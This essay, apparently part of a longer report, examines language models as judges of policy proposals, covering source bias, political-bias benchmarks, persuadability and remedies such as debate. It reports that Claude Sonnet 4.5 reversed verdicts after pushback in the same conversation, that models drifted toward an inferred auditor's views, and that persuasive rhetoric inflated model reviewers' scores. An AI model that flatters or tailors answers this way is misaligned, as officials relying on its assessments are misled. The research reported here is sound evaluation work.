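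An unexpected author can be especially informative. Suppose an association of bus companies would endorse a congestion charge 90% of the time if the charge would work and 60% of the time if it wouldn't, because its members gain passengers either way. A motorists' club would endorse a charge that works 30% of the time and one that doesn't only 5% of the time. A council officer starts out thinking that the charge has a 50% chance of working. After an endorsement from one of these groups, the chance becomes:

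- Bus companies: 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.60) = 60%
- Motorists' club: 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.05) ≈ 86%

The motorists' endorsement is stronger evidence because the club would rarely endorse a bad scheme. Claude Sonnet 4 gave roughly this reasoning for Lindner. It depends on the club having actually written the paper and giving up something significant by endorsing the scheme. A club that expects an exemption for its members gives up much less than it seems to.

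By this standard, most of the effect in Germani and Spitale's experiment is bias. The label "a person from China" gives no information about the author's expertise or financial interests. If anything, a Chinese citizen who publicly supports Taiwan's independence may face serious consequences for it, which would be a reason to take the statement as sincere rather than to rate it at zero.

As a remedy, Loi proposes keeping three questions separate: how good the argument is, how credible the source is on this subject, and whether the source really wrote the text. If a bus company forecasts its own passenger numbers, a reader can reasonably trust the forecast less, but the company's name doesn't affect whether the paper's conclusion follows from the forecast. In the written assessments Loi examined, the models tended to combine these questions in a single score.

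He would let the judge weigh the source in context, because no list of rules can cover every interest and every cost. He accepts that two systems could follow the same principles and reach different verdicts. That is awkward for a government office, which has to treat applicants alike and explain its decisions to those it turns down, though it may be fine in a debate. A fixed procedure would suit the office better. The model could first assess the argument without the author's name and then, in a separate request, list the claims that rest on the author's word and any relevant expertise or interests. An official could then see where the name made a difference.

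The press release on Germani and Spitale's study, published by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, similarly recommends running a question with and without the source, and asking for separate scores for evidence, logic, clarity and the treatment of counter-arguments. In the University of Zurich's *LLM judgement*, Spitale goes further and says that models should be "useful assistants, but never judges". The experiment alone doesn't justify such a broad rule, because an office can prevent much of the effect by deleting the name. Deleting it from the cover may not be enough, though, since a paper that cites several of its author's earlier reports or repeats a party's slogan can still reveal who wrote it.

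## Whose side models take: comments on US federal rules

A model judge can favour some interests through the objections it raises or omits, even when every name is removed. Researchers can check for this using US federal rulemaking, where people and organisations have submitted millions of written objections to draft rules.

Congress leaves much of the detail of its laws to federal agencies. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone can comment on it, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues the final rule. Courts also expect it to answer the significant ones. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. They found that industry comments are mostly about costs, law firms' comments are mostly about legal authority, and labor unions write most often about safety. When agencies added new provisions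 to a final rule, they adopted wording from 26% of the comments linked to those provisions.

The researchers used part of this collection to build DOCKETBench, a test that compares models' comments with real ones on 558 sets of proposed rules. For each set, the model received a list of provisions, such as a reporting duty or a deadline, and wrote claims about them. Real comments on the same rules supplied 43,371 distinct claims, counting a campaign letter that thousands of people sent only once.

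Spangher and colleagues asked models which comments the public was likely to submit, although they describe the task as asking how a rule should change. They suggested that the models consider industry, advocacy groups, individuals and legal experts, but didn't mention unions. The results therefore show what the models predicted people would write. A model might answer differently if an official asked for its own assessment.

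The test used five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, and two Llama models from Meta. GPT-5, the most capable, dates from 2025 and ran on a low reasoning setting, so the results may not apply to the newest models.

### Agreement with industry, government and unions

For each claim a model wrote, a program found up to three similar claims in the real comments, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each pair made the same point. Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched a human claim. Most of the others were about a subject that commenters had raised but made a point that no commenter had. Some of those points may have been good ones that everybody missed, but the benchmark can't identify them because it measures only how closely claims resemble the comments.

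To see whose side the models took, the researchers used only the pairs in which the two claims made the same point or took opposite positions on it:

agreement = same ÷ (same + opposing)

Suppose a draft rule would let airlines inspect a part every 600 flight hours instead of every 300, and a union wants to keep the limit at 300. A model claim that supports 300 hours counts as the same as the union's, and one that supports 600 counts as opposing. A request to clarify who keeps the inspection records counts as related, and the score excludes it. If comparing the model's claims with the union's produces 12 same pairs, 18 opposing pairs and 70 others, the model's agreement with the union is 12 ÷ (12 + 18) = 0.40.

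| Who wrote the claims | Government | Industry | Individuals | Advocacy groups | Experts | Labor unions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
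| Human commenters | too few pairs | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.71 | too few pairs | too few pairs |

All five models agreed most with government or industry commenters, and four of the five agreed least with unions. "Government" here means public bodies that sent in comments, such as state agencies, so high agreement with this group doesn't mean a model sided with the agency proposing the rule.

GPT-5's scores range only from 0.61 to 0.68. The margin of error on its union score runs from 0.53 to 0.71. That range includes its scores for every other group, so its apparent lean against unions could be chance. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B show much larger gaps between groups.

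Part of the gap between unions and other groups comes from the subjects unions write about. Three quarters of the union claims in the benchmark concerned safety, compared with 14% of other groups' claims, and the models agreed less with safety arguments no matter who made them. Adjusting for this removes about half of the gap.

Human commenters also agree with unions less than with other groups. Randomly chosen commenters agreed with others on the same rule 75% of the time overall and 67% of the time with unions, though the union figure rests on only six pairs. In a larger comparison of comments on different rules from the same agency, people agreed with union claims 14% of the time and with other groups' claims 23% to 36% of the time. Spangher and colleagues write in their main text that models agree with unions even less than people do, but they conclude in an appendix that models are no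 more opposed to unions than other commenters are. The figures fit the appendix's conclusion better.

The models seem to side with the typical commenter, which is a problem if the minority is right. For example, if only the union warns that an inspection interval is dangerous, it could still be right no matter how many airlines disagree.

A low score can also come from arguing both sides. The instructions asked for several perspectives, and a model that listed one claim for and one against every point would score about 0.5 with every group. When the models directly addressed a union claim, the same list included claims on both sides 33% of the time, compared with 17% for other groups' claims. The models didn't overlook unions' claims more than other groups', since the human claims they reproduced came from each group roughly in proportion to its share of the comments.

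The scores also depend on which model judges the pairs. Four other models confirmed only 18% to 33% of the pairs that GPT-4o-mini had labelled as opposing, and labelled most of the rest as related. When the researchers recalculated the results with two different judges, unions still had the lowest agreement, but the order of the models changed. The table is therefore better evidence that unions score low than that GPT-5 is fairer than Llama.

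An official might try to correct the slant by telling the model to write as a union. This changed the GPT models' agreement with unions by only a few points, although it raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.26 to 0.44. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments on other rules raised the share of its claims that matched real ones from 18.1% to 24.7%, compared with 20.3% when it wrote in the roles of seven different groups. An office that wants to know what unions think should therefore give the model unions' past comments or ask the unions directly.

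### Mild criticism

The models' predicted comments were also much milder than real ones. The table shows the agency actions requested in GPT-5-mini's claims and in the human claims.

| What the claim does | GPT-5-mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a modification | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Opposes the proposal | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Supports the proposal | 2.2% | 12.2% |
| Gives information | 5.7% | 10.9% |
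| Asks for an exemption | 1.1% | 2.7% |

GPT-5-mini's arguments also differed in kind from people's. About 60% of its claims were procedural, for example that a provision was unclear, compared with 16% of human claims. Arguments from values such as fairness made up 4.5% of its claims and 26.6% of human claims.

The instructions probably account for some of this, because they called for concrete points about particular provisions, which encourages suggestions for edits. Someone who thinks an agency should abandon the whole rule has no obvious provision to comment on. But the model was also told to predict what real people would write, and it greatly underestimated how often they would oppose the rule outright.

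Suppose an agency proposes that every small farm file a monthly report that nobody will use. A model might suggest a clearer form, a longer deadline and a help line. The agency could accept all three and still have a rule that wastes farmers' time. Because the model rarely opposes anything outright, an official can infer almost nothing from its lack of opposition about whether this rule is bad.

The number of objections a model raises isn't a useful warning either. GPT-5-mini wrote a median of 46 claims per set of rules and never more than 108, while the number of human claims ranged from 3 to 12,857. The two counts were almost unrelated. If an official receives 46 criticisms of a draft, a harmless draft would probably have received about as many.

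It makes more sense to ask the model directly whether the agency should adopt, change or withdraw the proposal, and to request the best case for each. This lets the model object to the whole rule. But a direct question can also lead a model to reject most proposals. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* asked models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss referendums. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's company xAI, voted yes on only three, and Mistral Large, a French model, on eight. A "no" from either would be as uninformative as a request for modification from GPT-5-mini.

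An office can test a model's verdicts by first giving it several old proposals, including some that clearly failed and some that worked. If the model recommends modifying all of them, or rejects all of them, its verdict on a new proposal isn't very useful. The old proposals should be obscure, since the model's training data may include the outcomes of famous ones.

People's comments aren't a standard of correctness. Companies and unions have interests to defend, and agencies disagreed with 35% of the comments they answered. Some of the 30.4% of claims that opposed a proposal were surely wrong. DOCKETBench shows that GPT-5-mini underestimates opposition to the proposals, but not how much opposition they deserved.

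### Left and right in the Swiss votes

A model that rejects most proposals can appear to have a political lean even if it has none. Of the 48 Swiss proposals, 23 were progressive and 17 were conservative. A model that rejected all 40 would match the right on 23 votes and the left on 17, so it would appear to lean right even though it treated every proposal the same way. Grok came close to this, rejecting 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones.

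The same study gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss candidates fill in before elections. On average, the models answered to the left of parliament, and they generally agreed most with left-wing parties. On the referendums, however, five of the eight models with usable results agreed most with a centrist party. The study concludes that models support progressive principles but become more cautious when deciding on a concrete policy.

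The results don't fully support that explanation. The questionnaire also contains concrete policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 Swiss francs a month, and it came with arguments for and against. In the main referendum test, the models saw only a short summary of each proposal. The questionnaire also let models answer "rather yes" or "rather no", while the referendums required a plain yes or no. Any of these differences could have changed the answers, but the questionnaire still predicted the votes poorly.

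*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) also used concrete proposals, comparing models' predicted votes with the recorded votes of real parties. It found left-leaning or centrist positions and a bias against right-conservative parties. So models can still lean left when judging real proposals, though less uniformly than questionnaires suggest.

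### Tests by AI companies

AI companies test for another kind of bias, in which a model treats people and arguments from the two sides differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the charged liberal version mentions "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative one describes an invasion.

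GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, including presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side and amplifying the user's language. The scale runs from 0 for no bias to 1. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little bias, while charged questions produced more, with charged liberal questions having the largest effect. An official can therefore reduce the problem by keeping slogans out of the request.

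OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT answers have nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how often policy questions get slanted answers.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposite sides, such as Democratic and Republican health care policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

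Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers as well as its competitors', which is a concern. GPT-5 also graded a sample, and the two graders agreed on 92% of individual pairs. They disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted an answer that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. An office could make the same mistake by treating a vague answer as unbiased.

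The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ran Anthropic's test on newer models. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 90% for GPT-5.5, 82% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 53% for Grok 4.3. Differences in settings may explain part of the gap between Grok 4.3 and the older Grok 4. Still, an office that chose Grok because of the 2025 result would need to retest it after every update.

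### Differences in tone

A model can help both sides and still describe them differently. Phan and colleagues asked models to argue for and against 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A judge then looked for 38 techniques that can tilt an answer, including selective examples, extra caveats for one side and stricter demands for evidence from the other. The resulting sentiment consistency score was 38.0% for GPT-5.5, 40.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25.2% for Grok 4.3.

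GPT-5.5 and Gemini score far lower on this test than on Anthropic's. One reason is that the paired topics differ in more than their politics. Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, for example, governed at different times and did different things, so a fair critic would write different things about them. The score also measures how much the two answers differ without showing which side benefits, so it is a useful warning that answers may differ in tone but can't measure how far left or right a model leans.

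The researchers also report a second score, helpfulness consistency, on which GPT-5.5 got 76.3%. Despite its name, this score is an average over individual answers. A model that fully helped the left and refused to help the right would get 50%, and so would a model that gave everyone half-useful answers. An office would need separate scores for each side to tell these two models apart.

### Asking people instead of a model judge

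The company tests use models to detect bias, but the public may judge bias differently. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. After a small change to the instructions, many of the models gave answers that users considered more neutral and trusted more.

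Another study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), had 7,434 American participants and covered 20 disputed issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Participants stated their own position on an issue, then read a model's answer to a question based on a real Reddit post. They rated how much they approved of the answer without knowing which model had written it.

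On average, ordinary answers from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick received more approval from the liberal side, while Grok 4.1's lean changed from issue to issue. The first four didn't lean liberal on every issue, because on a few, most of the models' ordinary answers were on the conservative side.

The researchers also had GPT 5.4 write balanced answers, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about the trade-offs. The two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5% on average. People's approval was less than 10% lower than for answers that argued only for their own side. An office could easily ask for this format, but it would get a fair description of the dispute instead of a verdict.

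Any such measurement may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions, sometimes indicating that the user was a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat. All six moved further right for the Republican than left for the Democrat. The paper's explanation is that models already adapt their ordinary answers to the kind of person they expect to run such a test.

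Another explanation is that the models' ordinary answers were already close to Democrats' answers, which left little room to move closer. Either way, a minister's adviser who mentions the minister's party may get a different assessment than a civil servant who doesn't.

### What neutral means when evidence favours one side

A US executive order of July 2025 aims to keep "woke" AI out of government, but Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that it wasn't clear how companies could comply. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition. Its own test measures whether a model treats the two sides equally, while Stray and colleagues look for the answer that both sides approve of equally and as highly as possible. Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, by rewarding answers halfway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example.

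All of these definitions work best when people disagree about values. Suppose instead that one party wants to expand California's tobacco control programme and another wants to abolish it, claiming the programme never reduced smoking. There is good evidence that it did. An accurate answer would contain stronger evidence for the first party, so it could lose points on Anthropic's test, and people who believe the programme failed might approve of it less. An answer halfway between "a large reduction" and "no reduction" would claim a small reduction, which might also be wrong.

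The researchers are aware of the problem. Anthropic wants Claude to be factually accurate and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Phan and colleagues write that their training leaves consensus positions alone and that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus. They suggest developers could aim for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group that studies an issue and recommends a policy.

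Stray and colleagues restrict their definition to questions about values, such as whether to favour carbon taxes, and exclude factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. This limit is sensible, but a policy proposal usually raises both kinds of question, and approval ratings can't settle how much a carbon tax would cut emissions.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) addresses the problem more directly, with standards for neutral answers written by senior experts. Under these standards, a model fails if it treats strongly and weakly supported claims as equals, or if it refuses when a user asks for the case for one side. A model could therefore write the best case for abolishing the tobacco programme on request, but in an assessment it would have to say that the claim about smoking is wrong.

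Some researchers doubt that politically neutral models are possible. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that a left lean follows from the goals that developers train models to pursue. If so, a model could lean left without making factual mistakes, by giving more weight to some values than a conservative would.

Phan and colleagues' results count against the strongest version of this argument. They trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts, which raised its sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its policy preferences also became more centrist. Developers can evidently change a model's lean, but this doesn't settle whether they should, because a centrist weighting of values is still a choice of values.

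It helps officials to ask the two kinds of question separately. The model can first estimate the policy's effects, with the evidence for each estimate, and then explain how people with different priorities would judge those effects. Equal treatment is a reasonable standard for the explanation, but the estimates should follow the evidence, even if one party likes the result much less than the other.

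The official can also test whether the model applies the same standard of evidence to both sides, for example by inventing two trials with the same sample size, methods and results, one supporting a left-wing policy and the other a right-wing one. If the model calls the first result convincing and the second preliminary, that is probably bias, although the difference could also come from earlier research on the two policies in its training data. Asking the model to judge each trial only on the information given makes that second explanation less likely.

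In some cases, such as right-to-carry laws, researchers disagree about what the evidence shows. A model that reports only that the laws increase violent crime may look biased to a conservative, and one that gives both views equal space may look biased to a researcher who finds the evidence convincing. A model would be more useful to both if it rated the strength of the evidence and listed which studies would change its estimate, so that they could check its reasons.

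## Weak proposals that are well argued

A model that applies one standard of evidence to both parties can still overrate a weak proposal because it is well written. Any group can now have a language model polish its proposal before an official has another model judge it. A good evaluator should change its verdict when the reasons improve, but not when only the writing does. Persuadability, which is how far a verdict changes with the advocate's skill while the facts stay the same, doesn't distinguish between these cases, because a skilled advocate may find a better point or just express the same point better.

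The most detailed test of persuadability comes from law. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had stronger and weaker models argue both sides of 15 real cases before model judges. Five cases each came from US appeals courts, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court, and at least one human judge had dissented in every case.

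In a split decision, competent judges reach opposite conclusions from the same facts and arguments, so there is no agreed right answer. Contested policy questions also lack one. But a court must choose between two parties under existing law, while a council can pick a third option. A court also hears both sides, while a policy paper given to a model usually presents only one.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, with instructions to be honest and keep to the facts. A judge then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always from two different advocates, and named the winner. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 judges, many of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, in about 24,000 trials.

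Each advocate argued for either side at random, so a judge that ignored the arguments would let each advocate win about half the time. For any two advocates, A and B:

persuadability = |A's wins − B's wins| ÷ (2 × number of trials)

If A wins 75 trials out of 100, the score is 50 ÷ 200 = 0.25, the distance between A's win rate and 50%. The maximum is 0.5. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and 0.20, so the better advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. A little of this is chance. With about 100 trials per pair, a judge that tossed a coin would score around 0.04, because a lead for either advocate counts as persuasion.

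The table shows six of the judges. The first column of figures covers the pair of advocates with the widest gap, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o. The second shows how often the verdict changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two parties. For the last two columns, the judge decided the case without reading any arguments, then read one argument for the side it had ruled against, either in a new conversation or as a reply to its first answer.

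| Judge | Stronger advocate wins | Verdict changes after swapping order | Changes after one argument, new conversation | Changes after one argument, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
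| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano followed the better advocate least often (first column), probably because it couldn't distinguish better arguments from worse ones. Swapping the order changed 58% of its verdicts, slightly more than the 50% expected from coin tosses. An office that used the first column alone to choose the model that is hardest to persuade would therefore pick the worst judge in the table.

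Gemini's 11% may only be ordinary variation between runs. It gave its usual answer 92% of the time when it decided cases without arguments, and at that rate two runs of the same request could differ up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives 6%, well below its 18% after the swap, so the order affected Claude's verdicts.

The one-sided test is closest to policy work, because a proposal normally contains only arguments in its favor. The three leading models changed few verdicts after reading one opposing argument in a new conversation, while the other three changed most of theirs. Claude changed its verdict far more often when the argument came after its own answer in the same conversation, which Suttle and Lillis attribute to sycophancy. An official who disputes Claude's verdict would therefore do better to raise the objection in a new conversation.

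### Better points or better wording

A judge that sides with the better advocate is at fault only if that advocate won on style. Suttle and Lillis say they can't calculate how much of the effect is due to content and how much to style, but they found some signs that content matters. In half the trials, the advocates had a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should help a weak advocate who would otherwise miss the best points. With the summary, the gap between advocates shrank for 14 of the 20 judges, though never by more than chance could explain. When the same advocate argued both sides and only one side had the summary, that side won more often in all eight match-ups. It won between 51% and 68% of the time, so better points gave a fairly small advantage.

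The advocate's skill also usually mattered more in US cases than in Irish ones. Models know more US law, so they may recognise a good legal argument more easily in those cases. There were only five cases per jurisdiction, so the difference could also come from the cases themselves. The number of points an advocate made had no consistent effect. Five judges clearly favoured the side with more points, and three favoured the side with fewer.

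Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both chose GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the model judges did. The model judges also consistently found GPT-4o the weakest advocate, but neither graduate did. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs (kappa 0.12), so their ratings are a poor standard for the models. Suttle and Lillis leave the comparison with experienced judges to later research.

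### Persuasive language and plausible explanations

Tests using mathematics can show whether persuasion leads to wrong verdicts, which split decisions can't. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 model judges to score solutions with deliberate errors from 0 to 5. They then added sentences meant to influence the judge, such as flattery, without changing the mathematics. Scores rose by up to 8% on average, and larger models weren't reliably more resistant. Among the four judges reported in detail, GPT-3.5 Turbo raised its score the most, from 3.88 to 4.19.

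Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges are vulnerable to persuasive language, but the results for GPT-4o are mixed. Adding persuasive language to wrong solutions lowered its scores in 28 of the 42 combinations of technique and problem set. A more serious problem is that GPT-4o gave these solutions about 3 out of 5 even without it, although some may have deserved partial credit for correct steps.

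Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* that ordinary reasons can mislead judges as much as deliberate persuasion can. Fourteen judges saw an image, a question and an answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The study varied the text accompanying the answers but kept the answers the same.

| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
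|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Across 41 persuasive techniques, the amount of rhetoric did not correlate with the damage. Generic text that gave no specific reasons made the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, so they were probably persuaded by the specific support for it. A filter for flattery or emotional language would miss such support.

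The explanations made the judges more likely to accept any answer, without clearly changing how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points because the test had similar numbers of right and wrong answers, so the extra right answers accepted nearly offset the extra wrong ones. If the same rates applied to 100 policy proposals, 80 of them bad, adding plain explanations would raise the number of bad proposals accepted from 46 to 56 and the number of good ones from 15 to 17.

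Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when explanations came with them, while rejections by the eight open models fell by about 20 points. But these judges could check each answer against an image, whereas a model that reads a traffic forecast often has only the author's explanation.

### Confident writing in research papers

Research papers are closer to policy papers in length and style. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested six model reviewers on 504 AI papers, which Claude Opus 5 had rewritten in a confident and a cautious style, with instructions to keep the scientific content. All six favoured the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious one. Nearly all six showed this preference both for papers the conference had accepted and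 for those it had rejected.

The cautious versions hedged unusually often, with 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. Only two of the six reviewers scored the confident versions clearly above the originals, so a large part of the effect was a penalty for heavy hedging.

A hedge may also be more than style. In their test of scientific claims, Chen and colleagues treated deleting a hedge as a change of substance, so a judge could reasonably score a cautious paper and a confident one differently. But if both papers have the same weak evidence, a judge that rewards certainty penalises the more honest author.

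In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models to rewrite 120 papers, varying six aspects of presentation separately. Placing more emphasis on favourable comparisons in the results raised the AI reviewers' scores by 0.29 points on average, and placing less emphasis on them lowered scores by 0.30. More sophisticated vocabulary and sentences changed scores by only 0.02. The rewriting models could also alter tables and captions, so some of the gain may have come from making the evidence easier to find, which is a real improvement.

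The qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, is closer still to government work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a model grading the exam overvalued length and conventional style, and sometimes rated fatally flawed answers as nearly good enough to pass. The model's assessments were very different from the human committee's.

### An experiment on policy proposals

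None of these studies used policy proposals, and no published study appears to vary a proposal's substance and its prose separately. To do so, a researcher could write a strong and a weak case for one action on each of 50 policy problems. The strong case might cite a randomised trial, include all the costs and answer the main objection. The weak one might cite a before-and-after comparison, omit maintenance costs and ignore the objection.

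An editor would then write each case in plain and in polished prose. Experts would confirm that both versions make the same claims with the same certainty, and that the plain one is clear, since confusing writing is a fair reason for a lower score. The model would score the strength of the case in all 200 papers, each in a separate request. Suppose these were its average scores out of 10:

| Substance | Plain prose | Polished prose |
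|---|---|---|
| Strong | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Weak | 5.0 | 7.0 |

The average effects would be:

- Better substance: [(6.8 − 5.0) + (7.6 − 7.0)] ÷ 2 = 1.2 points
- Better prose: [(7.6 − 6.8) + (7.0 − 5.0)] ÷ 2 = 1.4 points

Polished writing would raise the scores of weak proposals more than those of strong ones, shrinking the gap between them from 1.8 points to 0.6. In an office with a pass mark of 7, the average polished weak proposal would pass and the average plain strong one would fail.

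Assessing the model as a judge requires measuring both effects, because a model whose scores are unaffected by prose may also be unaffected by substance. The sizes of the effects also depend on how weak the weak cases are and how much the editor polishes the writing, so policy analysts should score the same papers for comparison. If polish also raised the analysts' scores for weak cases by 2 points, replacing the analysts with the model would not make this particular problem worse.

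### Human evaluators

Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a small experiment in which people rated identical research lower when the English seemed less like a native speaker's. The model reviewers in their own test showed no clear preference for native-sounding English, so models may treat a charity whose staff write in a second language more fairly than human reviewers do.

People, too, are persuaded more by some advocates than by others. When chatbots argued for or against policies in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted people's views the most and Grok 4 the least.

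Medical papers sometimes contain spin, which presents a trial's results as better than they are. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, 2025) found that spin in abstracts influenced 22 models more than it influenced human experts. Policy reports can spin a disappointing pilot in the same way, so the finding is some reason to expect that a policy specialist would resist spin better than a model, at least one from 2025 or earlier.

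### Remedies

Telling the judge to ignore persuasion is easy but not very effective. When Hwang and colleagues tried this with one model, the instruction weakened the effect of some persuasive techniques but not others. Asking for step-by-step reasoning tended to raise the inflated scores further, because the persuasive language appeared in the judge's reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning had made models better at predicting policy effects in He's test, but an office can't assume that it helps with every task.

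Telling the model to be stricter doesn't solve the problem either. In Li and colleagues' test, a stricter prompt lowered scores by 1.36 points on average but didn't consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to presentation. An office that used it would reject more proposals and could still rank one proposal above another because it was better presented.

Cai and colleagues had more success with two other instructions. Telling judges to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25%, and having them answer the question themselves first increased it by 13%. The results varied widely between models, and one rejected slightly fewer wrong answers after the conservative instruction. Answering first is easy to adapt to policy. An official can ask the model what a congestion charge would do to traffic before showing it the proposal, and then ask which evidence in the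 proposal justifies any change in its estimate.

Hearing the opposing case helps people more reliably than it helps models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had people choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. After they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is modestly better than guessing. A single adviser arguing for one answer didn't improve accuracy. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

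Debate may protect a model judge from a bad adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), model judges became more accurate when a single adviser argued for the right answer and much less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. Their accuracy varied less when two debaters argued opposite sides. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier experiments found that debate can work better than a single adviser when the debaters present evidence from a text the judge can't see. That suits policy work, where an opposing debater could mention a failed trial that the proposal leaves out.

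A debate can also reward the more skilful side, as the court cases showed. An office can limit this by having the same model write both arguments at the same length and by checking the facts in each.

Another idea is to have one model extract a proposal's claims and evidence, and a second model score only that list. There seems to be no published test of this. The nearest evidence is in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026), which planted flaws such as unrealistic timetables and missing cost justifications in six real British grant applications. A small open model caught more flaws when it reviewed each application in parts rather than whole. Having it review in five different roles was no better than a single reading. All the methods missed most clarity flaws, such as unexplained abbreviations.

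Extraction could carry a paper's spin into the list. Yun found that models repeated spin in their plain-language summaries. They could generally recognise it when asked, and suitable instructions reduced its effect. The list should record facts that wording can't easily change, such as what the researchers measured, how many people or places they studied, what they compared them with and what they found. For the council's prediction that traffic will fall by 15%, an entry might read "forecast by the scheme's own consultants, based on one city, no comparison group", which an official can check against the paper in a minute.

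## A charity that asked models to criticise its own research

An office can also use a model to find faults in its own work before acting on it. GiveWell, an American charity that recommends grants in global health, tried this between May and September 2025. Its staff call it red teaming, which means looking for ways their conclusions could be wrong. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes the results for six kinds of programme.

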